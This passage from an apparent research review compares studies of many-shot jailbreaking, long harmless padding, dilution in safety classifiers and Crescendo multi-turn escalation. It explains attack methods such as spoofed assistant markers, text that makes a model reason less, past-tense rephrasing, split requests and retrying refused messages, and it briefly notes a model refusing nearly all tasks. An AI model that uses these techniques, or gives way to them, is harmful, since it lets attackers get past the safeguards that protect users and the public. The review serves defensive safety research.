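Anthropic's main text says these figures are for questions about deception, while the appendix says the questions came from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right. Without a defence, the 205-example attack succeeded on 73% of deception questions and on about 59% of questions averaged over the four categories, and the 61% here is much closer to the average.

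A theory of in-context learning would predict the weak effect of the refusals. If each refusal cancels one harmful example, as it roughly would in the Bayesian theory of Wolf and colleagues, the model faces about 185 harmful examples instead of 205. Going by Anthropic's earlier results, that should lower the success rate by three or four percentage points. The measured drop was seven points, larger than predicted but still small. Anthropic points out that the defender would have to add more refusals as the attacker adds more examples, which is impractical.

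The warnings are more informative about length. With two short warnings added, Claude 2.0 refused almost every harmful question after 205 compliant examples. The model could therefore still refuse in a context of that size, and the examples had changed whether it did. This counts against a version of the length explanation in which refusal simply stops working in long contexts, although a defender of that explanation could reply that the warnings restored a cue the model had learned in short ones.

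Anthropic did not measure how often the warned model refused harmless questions, and a model that refuses everything would also score close to 0%. The test also used a fixed attack, whereas a real attacker could adjust the examples to counter the warning.

### Training on longer attacks

Meta claims to have largely solved the problem in its Llama 3 models by fine-tuning. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), long-context models are vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking unless the developer specifically trains against it. Meta therefore added fine-tuning examples in which the context shows unsafe behaviour and the model still answers safely. Meta reports that this neutralized the effect of longer attacks, even those with 256 examples, with little or no increase in refusals of harmless requests and little effect on most measures of helpfulness.

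The claim goes well beyond Anthropic's result, but the published evidence for it is limited. Meta gives the rates of unsafe answers only in a chart. It does not say how many examples the training prompts contained, so a reader can't tell whether 256 was within the trained range. The benchmark is internal, and Meta acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce its numbers. Meta compared its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, to two unnamed competitors. Llama produced fewer unsafe answers than either competitor but refused more harmless requests than one of them. Meta did not measure false refusals on many-shot prompts, because it had no set of harmless many-shot prompts.

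Meta's test may also have been easier to pass than Anthropic's, because it ended each dialogue with a question unrelated to the previous ones. Anthropic had found that examples usually work less well when their topic differs from that of the final question.

Ackerman and Panickssery provide an outside check on Meta's claim, although they did not set out to test it. They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller model from the same family, and their replication showed that attacks with 48 examples still worked on it. Either Meta's fix was less effective in the small model, or it did not extend to these attacks. Meta reports that its 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter models to become equally safe.

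Ackerman and Panickssery tried two defenses. The first was to clean the input. Chat models receive conversations with special markers that show which text came from the user and which from the assistant, and they learn in training to treat text marked as the assistant's as their own. An attacker who can insert these markers can make invented replies look like the model's real ones. A company that hosts the model can strip the markers from user messages, so the attacker has to make up substitutes.

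The second repair was fine-tuning, which went as follows:

1. The researchers built many-shot attacks from harmful questions, with 8 to 49 examples each, and from insults, with 8 to 65 examples each.
2. They replaced the last answer in each attack with a refusal or a polite reply, so that the model saw a run of bad answers followed by a good one.
3. In half of the attacks they used the standard markers, and in the other half they used randomly chosen substitutes like those an attacker might invent after the input cleaning.
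4. They added ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, so that the model would not lose its conversational skills or its ability to learn from examples.
5. They trained all of the model's layers once through about 4,000 examples. In the attacks, training rewarded only the final good answer.

They then tested the models on new questions with up to 48 examples. The table gives the share of answers to the longest attacks that were inappropriate, averaged over two judge models. "Cleaned" means the attacker had to use substitute markers.

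| Question set | Original model | Original, cleaned | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful requests, second set | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Cleaning alone stopped the attacks that asked for harmful information but not the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it worked partly because the model was small and weak, and may not have understood the substitute markers as a conversation. Anthropic's experiments support that suspicion, since changing the speaker labels seemed to make the attack more effective on Claude 2.0, a much stronger model. Cleaning may therefore protect larger models less.

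Fine-tuning also changed the slope, which Anthropic's training had not done. For the second and third sets of harmful requests and for the insults, the downward slope flattened or turned slightly upward, so additional examples no longer made the bad answer more likely. The researchers had not used the sources of the second and third sets in training, so the model had learned more than a list of particular questions.

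For the first set, whose source the researchers did use in training, the slope became flatter but stayed negative. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work on the fine-tuned model for these questions at about 256 examples, or some 32,000 tokens. They could not test this because it exceeds the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. On this set, at least, fine-tuning seems to have increased the number of examples the attack needs without preventing it.

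The slope changed here but not in Anthropic's experiments. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the varied markers, and say that without them the fine-tuned model does not generalize beyond its training data. But the experiments also differed in the number of training examples, which matters more for the length explanation. Anthropic trained on at most 10 examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 and tested on up to 48, so all their tests fell within the trained range. The models differed too. Neither team varied the markers and the number of training examples separately, which could show which of them flattened the slope.

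The study shows that a developer can teach a small model to ignore a run of bad examples at the lengths used in training. This result fits both main explanations, because the training covered longer contexts (the length explanation) and also taught the model to refuse after compliant examples (the context-learning explanation).

### The cost to ordinary learning from examples

Anthropic had warned that a defence might damage useful abilities. If many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, a model that ignores harmful examples might also ignore examples that a user gives to explain a task.

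Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether the fine-tuned model could still learn from examples in its prompt. They used a puzzle with no instructions, which the model could solve only by learning from the examples. Each example paired a string of sixteen ones and zeros with the matching words for odd and even. With 1 to 64 examples, the fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original. This is a fairly narrow test, since the fine-tuning data also included artificial sequence puzzles, and users' own examples are usually messier.

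The other side effects were small. On a standard test of conversation, the original model scored 7.85 out of 10 and the fine-tuned one 7.73, a difference that chance could easily explain. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. However, the judges noticed a change of style. When they compared answers side by side in ordinary conversations, they preferred the original model's 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20%. Ackerman and Panickssery think more varied harmless training data would fix this.

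The researchers also tried adding a signal to the model's internal activations to help it tell the user's text from its own. A weak signal had no effect on the attack, while a strong one stopped the attack but disrupted ordinary in-context learning. This is some evidence that the attack and in-context learning share mechanisms. Another method was to train the model to predict the invented bad replies as well as the final good one. This flattened the slope very well, but they abandoned it as too dangerous because it meant training the model on harmful text.

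### Adding long documents to safety training

Many-shot prompts are only one kind of long input that can contain harm. In *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a training set of about 17,000 long prompts with safe answers, which average 40,900 tokens. Most of its eight tasks combine a harmless long context with a harmful or misleading question. Two hide harmful material in an otherwise harmless text, and one uses a context that is harmful throughout.

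They fine-tuned six open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, limiting prompts to 32,000 tokens. They also wrote a test of roughly a thousand multiple-choice questions about long documents. Each question offered four responses, one of which was safe and relevant, and the score is the percentage of questions on which the model chose it. All six models improved, and Qwen2.5 7B improved the most, from 51% to 67%.

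The team then repeated the test with limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, beyond anything in the training. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained from the training.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.4 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.1 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
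| InternLM2.5 7B | 6.3 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| InternLM3 8B | 7.9 | 7.2 | 7.5 |

Five of the six models kept their gains or increased them, while Llama 3.1 8B lost most of its gain. But the longer tests may not have been much longer, so this may be weaker evidence than it seems that safety training can carry over to contexts four times as long. The questions average 41,900 tokens, and in the 32,000-token test Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any question that exceeded the limit. If they treated the other limits the same way, a question of 50,000 tokens would be identical in the 64,000-token and 128,000-token tests. The models' scores before training also suggest that these two tests were similar, since none changed by more than 0.6 points between them.

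Huang and colleagues tested the role of length more directly with a control experiment. They made a short version of their data, with the same questions and answers but without the long contexts. They mixed each version in equal parts with LongAlign, a set of ordinary long prompts unrelated to safety, and trained two models on each mixture.

| Training data, each mixed with LongAlign | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
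|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF, a standard short safety set | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| BeaverTails, another short safety set | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| LongSafety without its long contexts | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| LongSafety in full | 54.5% | 63.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot get long-context safety by combining short safety data with ordinary long prompts. The full data produced the best scores, but the short version produced a little over 60% of the gain in both models. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the right questions and answers, whatever the length. The two standard sets were also short but helped much less.

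Length could explain at most the remaining four or five points in this experiment, and even these may have another cause. Some of the long contexts contained harmful material, so the full version also gave the models practice in answering safely after reading it. A version with equally long but harmless contexts would have separated the two effects.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the test's format is another weakness. They took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. A model that can pick the safe response out of four might still write a harmful one when it answers freely, so the scores can't be converted into the attack success rates that the many-shot studies report.

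### Longer reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can adjust how much the models write. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning helps OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks. Neither model had been trained against many-shot attacks.

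The clearest results come from arithmetic. The model received a problem and an instruction to ignore a marked passage, which the attacker filled with many worked examples that pushed the model toward a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for an attack of any given length, the success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer.

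In some cases, a little reasoning helped the attacker. When the target output was seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at the lowest level of reasoning, probably because the model did too little work to compute it. Success rose with slightly more reasoning, then fell toward zero as reasoning increased further.

A published sample of o1's reasoning suggests how the defence works. After 22 examples that all gave 42, the model's reasoning included the option of continuing the pattern, then the observation that the examples were in the passage it had to ignore. The examples still suggested an answer, but reasoning gave the model a chance to check that answer against its instructions before giving it. Reasoning also lengthens the context without weakening refusal, so refusal does not weaken with every extra token.

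It is unclear how far this carries over to requests for harmful information. Many-shot attacks with ordinary harmful requests succeeded less than 5% of the time on both models, which left little room for improvement. When the researchers rephrased the requests in the past tense, a known way of getting around refusals, success reached 25%, and more reasoning did not clearly reduce it. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this result to measurement error, because many of the past-tense questions ask how people once did something and the automatic grader marked general historical answers as harmful. If they are right, the true success rate was below 25%, but the experiment still doesn't show that more reasoning reduces it.

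The arithmetic task also differs from refusal in that its prompt states the rule the model must follow, whereas a model that refuses harmful requests has to rely on what it learned in safety training. Zaremba and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that their results concern how well a model applies a rule in unfamiliar situations, not whether it knows the right rule. More reasoning could therefore help a model whose safety training taught it the rule but not how to apply it after hundreds of bad examples, and do little for one that never learned the rule.

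Attackers can also get a model to reason less. When Zaremba and colleagues added text that did this to a 64-example attack, the attack became considerably more effective against o1-mini, though the effect was smaller against o1-preview. They note that developers could watch for answers with suspiciously little reasoning. At all but the lowest setting, the attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of answers with the most reasoning than on typical ones, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

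o1-preview and o1-mini were early reasoning models, so these figures may not describe the systems of 2026. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, extended the work to smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, and found that they too become more robust when they reason for longer. The benefit reversed when the intermediate steps were exposed, in which case more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Their finding concerns attacks in general, so it does not settle what happens with hundreds of examples. It does mean that a developer can't count on longer reasoning as a defence without also considering who can see it.

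## Long contexts filled with harmless text

Many-shot attacks change both the length and the content of a prompt. Padding a refused request with harmless text tests the effect of length separately. If length is what weakens refusal, the model should become less likely to refuse regardless of the padding's topic.

### Harmful, harmless and meaningless filler

Kim and colleagues tested this on six openly available models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, and Qwen 2.5 with 7, 14 and 72 billion. They chose 50 harmful requests that models refused when asked directly. Each prompt began with an instruction, continued with up to 128,000 tokens of filler (about the length of a novel) and ended with the request. GPT-4o judged the answers, and was 96% accurate in a check on 500 harmful questions and answers.

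The researchers compared filler made of harmful questions with compliant answers, as in many-shot jailbreaking, to harmless questions and answers, an equal mix of the two, a single repeated exchange, essays by the investor Paul Graham, and meaningless mock-Latin. Most of the tests used an instruction claiming that the model's safety rules no longer applied. The table gives the share of requests that five of the models complied with under that instruction, with no filler and with 128,000 tokens of it.

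| Filler | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 2% | 10% | 36% | 7% |
| Harmful questions and answers | 85% | 0% | 87% | 14% | 4% |
| Harmless questions and answers | 33% | 2% | 71% | 4% | 3% |
| Equal mix of the two | 68% | 0% | 50% | 1% | 13% |
| One harmful exchange, repeated | 79% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| One harmless exchange, repeated | 85% | 1% | 8% | 0% | 1% |
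| Meaningless questions and answers | 76% | 4% | 10% | 12% | 3% |
| Essays | 15% | 0% | 68% | 16% | 9% |
| Meaningless prose | 95% | 5% | 18% | 27% | 7% |

The sixth model, Llama 3.2 3B, complied with at most 9% of requests at this length.

Kim and colleagues conclude that context length is the main factor in whether these attacks work. Their best evidence comes from the three equally long sets of harmful examples. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 92% of requests after 128 long examples, 87% after 512 medium ones and 64% after 2,048 short ones. When the number of examples stayed at 128 and the total length varied, it complied with 92% of requests at 128,000 tokens, but only 4% at about 32,000 and 2% at about 8,000. For this model, the number of tokens mattered far more than the number of examples.

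In the table, only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B complied with most requests after at least one kind of filler at full length. Qwen 2.5 14B complied less often after every kind of filler than after none. Length alone does not explain these results, because compliance also varied with the kind of filler. Meaningless prose raised Llama 3.1 70B's compliance to 95% and essays raised it to only 15%, while Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 18% of requests after meaningless prose and 68% after essays.

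Whether harmless examples work as well as harmful ones also depends on length. Kim and colleagues write that harmless questions and answers consistently did better on the Llama models, which is true in short contexts but not at 128,000 tokens. With one to eight harmless exchanges, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 83% to 90% of requests, compared with 4% to 49% after harmful ones. At 128,000 tokens, the rates were 33% after harmless examples and 85% after harmful ones.

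Llama 3.1 8B complicates the comparison further. Under the main hostile instruction, it never complied with more than 10% of requests after the medium-length harmful examples. A second hostile instruction raised its compliance to 93% with two of these examples, but with 16 or more it complied with no requests under any instruction. Ackerman and Panickssery, though, reached 45% on one set of requests with 48 examples. The format may explain the gap. Kim and colleagues labelled the speakers in plain text, and when Ackerman and Panickssery replaced the model's own markers with substitutes, their success rate fell to 1%. If the model did not read the invented replies as its own, the harmful examples would have had much less effect, and harmless ones could easily have matched them.

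### The early peak and the hostile instruction

Success also rose and fell as length increased. In most models, compliance under the hostile instructions first peaked at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, and in some models rose again near the 128,000-token limit. With medium-length harmful examples, the success rate on Llama 3.1 70B rose from 3% with no examples to 49% with two. It was at or near zero by 16 examples, still only 4% with 256, and 85% with 512.

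The early peak seems to depend more on the number of tokens than on the number of examples. For Llama 3.1 70B, the peak came at one or two long examples, two medium ones or sixteen short ones, which is roughly 500 to 2,000 tokens in every case. With essays the peak came later, and compliance reached 86% at about 4,000 tokens and 91% at about 8,000, then fell to 17% at 64,000.

A few thousand tokens of essays therefore weakened refusal greatly, at least when a hostile instruction came first. But length alone cannot explain why attack success then fell. Kim and colleagues connect the fall to other research in which models lose track of material in long contexts, which suggests a possible reason for the whole curve. The hostile instruction comes at the start of the prompt, so as the filler grows, the model may lose track of the instruction that was making it comply. The general long-context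 decline would then hinder the attacker for much of the range.

Without the hostile instruction, the early peak disappears. Kim and colleagues also tested the harmful examples after an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant, with these results:

| Model | About 32,000 tokens | About 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2% | 10% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2% | 0% | 22% |
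| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 4% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Below 32,000 tokens, no model complied with more than 2% of requests. Three models still show the late rise, two of them strongly. The rise resembles a threshold and could mark the length at which safety training stops carrying over, but the filler in this test was harmful examples. Kim and colleagues don't report results for the ordinary instruction with harmless filler, which would test length most directly. They tested the other kinds of filler with the hostile instruction because it showed all three phases of the curve clearly. That choice is reasonable for studying the phases, but it makes the results a poor guide to how often long contexts weaken refusal in normal use.

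The late rise also occurs at the limit of what these models can read, where they may be failing at other tasks too. The researchers did not test ordinary tasks at the same lengths. They told the judge, GPT-4o, that a model that agrees to a request has probably given a harmful answer, so a rambling answer that begins by agreeing might count as a successful jailbreak. Long contexts did not produce such errors in every model, since the others scored low, but the jump to 92% could still include some.

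### Llama before and after tuning

To see what training after pretraining contributes, Kim and colleagues compared the tuned Llama 3.1 8B with its base version, which had only been pretrained. As the context-learning explanation predicts, the base model complied more after harmful examples and resisted well after harmless ones. Tuning reversed the order by making harmful examples less effective at jailbreaking the model and harmless ones more effective.

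This fits Meta's account of its training, which included fine-tuning Llama 3 models to answer safely after a run of unsafe examples. Such training would teach the model to resist a context full of harmful answers but nothing about a context full of harmless ones. But tuning also teaches a model to follow instructions, so the tuned version may have been better at obeying the hostile instruction at the start of the prompt. The comparison covers one small model and the researchers present it only as a chart, so it can't show which explanation is right.

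### The conflict over narrow examples

Anthropic had found that examples from a single unrelated category failed to jailbreak Claude 2.0, while diverse examples worked. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for diversity. They filled the context with harmful examples from one of six topics at a time. At about 126,000 tokens, every topic produced high compliance in the two most vulnerable models. Llama 3.1 70B's compliance ranged from 43% of requests after examples about discrimination to 100% after examples about crime. Qwen 2.5 7B's ranged from 46% to 96%.

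Kim and colleagues suggest that the source of the examples explains the disagreement. They took most of theirs from public datasets, whereas Anthropic generated new ones. Developers may have used the public data in safety training, so models could have learned to resist diverse examples from it. If so, the attack depends partly on harmful patterns the model has not seen.

The two experiments also covered different lengths. Anthropic's longest attacks on policy-breaking questions ran to almost 70,000 tokens, while the big increase in Kim and colleagues' data came between about 64,000 and 128,000. Around 64,000 tokens, examples about discrimination got Llama 3.1 70B to comply with only 2% of requests and Qwen 2.5 7B with 5%. These narrow examples failed, as Anthropic's had, but the diverse ones also failed at that length, with 4% and 7% compliance. The two findings may therefore be compatible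 if content determines the outcome at moderate lengths and a separate failure occurs near the limit of the context window.

The two studies also measured different things. Anthropic deliberately chose examples whose topic differed from that of the final questions. Kim and colleagues used the same 50 requests with every topic, so some of the requests may have matched the examples in topic.

### Harmless text and the position of the request

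A cleaner test would use no hostile instruction and no harmful examples. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined 80 harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless text that a language model wrote on a related subject. It reported both the attack success rate and a non-refusal rate, the share of answers that don't open with a standard refusal phrase.

| Model | Success without added text | Success with long harmless text |
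|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% |

Harmless text made harmful answers much more common for Llama and Qwen. Both models could still do what the request asked, which is good evidence that refusal can weaken faster than ability. In Mistral, ability weakened faster than refusal. It refused less often as the context grew, but its success rate fell slightly because more of its answers were useless. Counting only refusals would have made Mistral appear steadily more dangerous.

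On Llama 3.1 8B, however, Shah and colleagues found that irrelevant filler, in this case web page code, had much less effect than related text. They suggest that the model mostly ignores irrelevant text, but pays attention to related text and so less to the harmful request. Whether or not they are right, the result is hard to reconcile with the strict length explanation, under which any text of the same length should work.

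The position of the request also affected compliance. Shah and colleagues kept the context at 20,000 tokens and moved the request from the beginning to the end. Llama complied most often when the request came first, and both the attack's success rate and the non-refusal rate fell steadily as the request moved toward the end. Qwen was also most likely to comply when the request came first. When the request was in the first half but not at the very start, Qwen refused least but also gave the fewest harmful answers, apparently because it often missed the request. A browser-controlling agent built on GPT-4o was also easier to jailbreak when the harmful goal came first.

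Total length was the same in every position, so it can't explain these differences. Shah and colleagues propose that refusals in safety training usually come immediately after the request, so a request followed by 20,000 tokens looks unlike anything in that training. If so, the relevant length is the distance between the request and the answer, and placing the user's request after any long document, as they recommend, might be enough to fix the problem.

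Distance from the request can't explain many-shot jailbreaking, however, because the harmful question comes last and the model answers it immediately. It also can't explain the late rise in Kim and colleagues' data, since their filler came before the request.

### When the request is plain and the models are newer

Shah and colleagues' models date from 2024 or earlier, and three of the four are small. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested fifteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In their control condition, they inserted one of 100 harmful requests, word for word, at a random point in text from unrelated books. At the end, they used a neutral question to ask the model to use the inserted material.

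Without any book text, the models gave safe answers to 100% of the requests. With 16,000 tokens the average was 96%, and with 64,000 it was 95%. Fourteen of the fifteen models stayed at 89% or higher, but Gemini 3 Flash fell to 72% and then 55%. Most of these newer models therefore still answered safely after harmless text of a length that safety training may well have neglected, although many of them can read much more than 64,000 tokens.

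The scoring somewhat overstates the models' safety, because Fu and colleagues count every answer that falls short of full compliance as safe, even if the model never found the request in the book. They tested one model, GPT-oss-20b, on harmless requests hidden in the same way. Its accuracy fell from 95% without book text to 75% at 64,000 tokens, while its safety rate on harmful requests was still 99%. Up to a quarter of those safe answers could therefore reflect a failure to find the request, in which case general long-context decline made the model look safer.

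The results were different when Fu and colleagues divided each harmful request into incomplete pieces, scattered them through the book text and asked the same neutral question. In the hardest version, GPT-oss-20b's safety rate fell from 86% without book text to 40% at 64,000 tokens. It reconstructed comparable harmless requests 100% of the time at both lengths, so the decline was in its refusals, not in its ability to read the context.

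This padding result fits the length explanation best, because ability held steady while refusal fell. But the same amount of book text hardly affected refusal when the request was left whole, so length seems to have reduced refusal by making an already disguised request harder to recognize as harmful. The effect also varied by model. Average safety across all fifteen models and three ways of splitting the request fell from 55% to 42%, but Qwen3-Next improved from 29% to 64% in the hardest version.

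More reasoning recovered part of the lost safety. With low reasoning, GPT-oss-120b gave safe answers to 72% of the split requests without book text and 12% at 64,000 tokens. With high reasoning, the figures were 92% and 63%. The extra reasoning helped more in longer contexts, which suggests that the model could often recognize the harm once it had worked through the material.

### Padding an agent's task

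An *agent* is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine or an email account, to carry out a task in several steps. Agents accumulate long contexts in ordinary use, so Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested padding on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks with simulated tools and matching harmless versions. They added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding and gave the agents detailed instructions so that the difficulty of planning would not obscure the effect of length.

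The headline result is that models with context windows of one or two million tokens lost more than half of their performance on both harmless and harmful tasks by 100,000 tokens. Their detailed results vary much more:

| Model | Performance as random padding grew | Refusal of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens; harmful tasks fell to a third | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
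| Grok 4 Fast | Both kinds collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, reaching zero at 200,000 | Fell from about 80% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Harmless tasks fell by 10 points; harmful tasks rose slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then fell back | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit of its context window |
| GPT-5 | Harmful tasks were low from the start and fell slightly; harmless tasks were stable up to 10,000 tokens, where testing stopped | Very high throughout, up to 150,000 tokens |

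Hadeliya and colleagues are inconsistent about how far Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell at 200,000 tokens. Their abstract gives a rate of about 10%, but their discussion of the results says the rate fell by half, which would put it at about 40%. Either way, the lower refusal rate did not help the attacker, because at that length the agent could no longer complete even harmless tasks.

GPT-4.1 nano, by contrast, refused more as the padding grew. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused these refusals. An agent that has lost track of its task may decline to continue, and the judge would record that as a refusal. The refusal rate was lower at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, even though performance had declined further, so refusals did not simply rise as performance fell.

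These results count against a general rule that longer harmless text weakens refusal, since the refusal rate rose in one model, fell in another and stayed high in a third. They support the general long-context decline for GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4 Fast, but DeepSeek V3.1 was much more robust, and GPT-5 is hard to assess because it refused nearly everything from the start. Comparisons between models are less certain because the researchers could not separate the models' own refusals from any safety filters the hosting companies may have added.

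Hadeliya and colleagues also found that the content of the padding mattered. For GPT-4.1 nano on harmful tasks, unrelated fiction reduced performance least, followed by related articles, random tokens and a list of other tasks to ignore. Padding also did more damage after the task description than before it. This seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues, who found that a request at the beginning was the most likely to succeed. The results may differ because a chat model only has to write one answer, so a loss of refusal helps the attacker directly, while an agent has to keep track of the task through many steps, which also gets harder as the task description gets farther away.

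Some agents refused only after they had begun the task. These late refusals were a small share of the total but became relatively more common in long contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that searches for information or sends a message before refusing may already have done some harm, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

### Dilution in safety classifiers

Companies often run a separate *safety classifier* alongside a chat model to label the user's message or the model's answer safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested fifteen such classifiers with a control that the chat-model experiments lack. One version of each test diluted a harmful passage by embedding it in harmless encyclopedia text. The other repeated the harmful passage until it filled the same length, which added no harmless text.

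As the context grew from about 250 words to about 32,000, the share of harmful passages that the classifiers caught fell from 76% to 25% when the rest of the text was harmless. When repeated copies of the harmful passage filled the whole context, the share fell only from 85% to 67.5%. Length alone accounts for about 18 points of the 51-point drop, and dilution for most of the rest. This comparison may understate the effect of length, because a classifier has many more chances to detect a passage that appears hundreds of times.

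Chen and colleagues then measured attention in six of the classifiers. As the harmless text around a harmful passage grew, attention on the passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level, and the verdicts shifted toward "safe". Splitting a long text into short pieces and checking each one separately restored most of the lost accuracy on average.

A similar mechanism might operate in chat models, which also have to notice that a request is harmful before they can refuse it. This would explain why Fu and colleagues' split requests were affected most by book text, since each piece gives only a weak sign of harm. It fits less well with Shah and colleagues' finding that irrelevant text had little effect on Llama, because unrelated encyclopedia articles were enough to mislead the classifiers.

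## Crescendo and gradual escalation over a few turns

The padding experiments used thousands or tens of thousands of tokens, and their results varied from model to model, whereas gradual escalation gets past refusals in conversations only a few pages long. The best-known version is Crescendo, which Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft described in 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025.

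Each of the attacker's messages after the first asks for a little more and refers back to what the model has just written. The attacker never has to state the goal, and the harmful text appears in the model's replies. In many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, the attacker supplies all the harmful examples.

### Microsoft's tests

The researchers first ran Crescendo by hand on ten forbidden tasks, ranging from political misinformation to instructions for making drugs. They tried each task on GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Gemini Ultra, Claude 2, Claude 3, and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The attack succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and model. Two of Gemini Pro's answers set off a filter in Google's chat product, so the researchers confirmed those two successes on the model without the filter.

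That figure comes from a generous test, which counted a combination as a success if any of up to four attempts worked. In most attempts, when the model rejected a message, the researchers edited it and sent it again, or started a new chat if the product didn't allow editing. The manual test also didn't include another attack with the same number of attempts and chances to retry, so it shows that these models were vulnerable, but not that using several turns was the cause.

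The automated version, Crescendomation, uses GPT-4 to write each message based on the target's last reply. Separate GPT-4 judges estimate how close the reply came to the goal and check whether the target refused. After a refusal, the tool deletes the message from the conversation and tries another wording, up to ten times. The researchers allowed ten rounds per conversation and ran ten separate conversations per task. They compared Crescendomation with four other attacks on 50 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection. The table gives the average success rate and, in brackets, the share of requests on which at least one run succeeded.

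| Attack | Form | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Several turns, adapted to each reply | 56.2% (98%) | 82.6% (100%) |
| PAIR | One prompt, rewritten after each failure | 40.0% (76%) | 33.0% (80%) |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | One prompt with 100 or more examples | 37.0% (86%) | 35.4% (88%) |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | Several turns, written in advance | 35.6% (82%) | 42.4% (92%) |
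| Chain of Attack | Several turns, adapted to each reply | 22.0% (22%) | 24.0% (24%) |

According to its abstract, Crescendo outperformed rival attacks by 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro. These figures are shares of Crescendo's own success rate, not percentage points. On GPT-4, for example, Crescendo beat PAIR by 16.2 points, which is 29% of Crescendo's 56.2% success rate. In points, the lead was 16 to 34 on GPT-4 and 40 to 59 on Gemini Pro. Those ranges include two rivals that also use several turns. Over the single-prompt attacks alone, the lead was 16 to 19 points on GPT-4 and 47 to 50 on Gemini Pro.

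On GPT-4, both of the other multi-turn attacks did worse than the single-prompt attacks, so spreading an attack over several turns was not enough to make it work. Chain of Attack may look weaker than it is, because the researchers used its default settings and apparently ran it only once per request. The many-shot attack may also look weaker than it is, because the researchers had no private model to write fresh examples and took theirs from a public dataset. Kim and colleagues suspect that models have learned to resist public examples.

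Some of Crescendo's lead also comes from its larger search budget. With ten runs per request, its lead over many-shot jailbreaking on Gemini Pro shrinks from 47 points to 12. Crescendo still has an advantage in that comparison because it can send ten or more messages per run, while many-shot jailbreaking sends only one prompt. On 100 requests from HarmBench, again with GPT-4 as the target, Crescendo succeeded on 63.2% of runs and many-shot jailbreaking on 38.9%.

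The researchers varied the attacker's persistence in two further tests. When they removed the option of rewording refused messages, GPT-4 still complied every time on one misinformation task, but some harder tasks became much more difficult. Doubling the number of rounds to 20 made up for only part of the loss. They also replayed messages from successful conversations with other models, word for word, to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Most tasks still worked, though usually less often than with messages written for the target, and a few almost never did. A replay can't adapt to the target, so adaptation isn't essential. But an earlier search had already selected the replayed messages for their success on other models.

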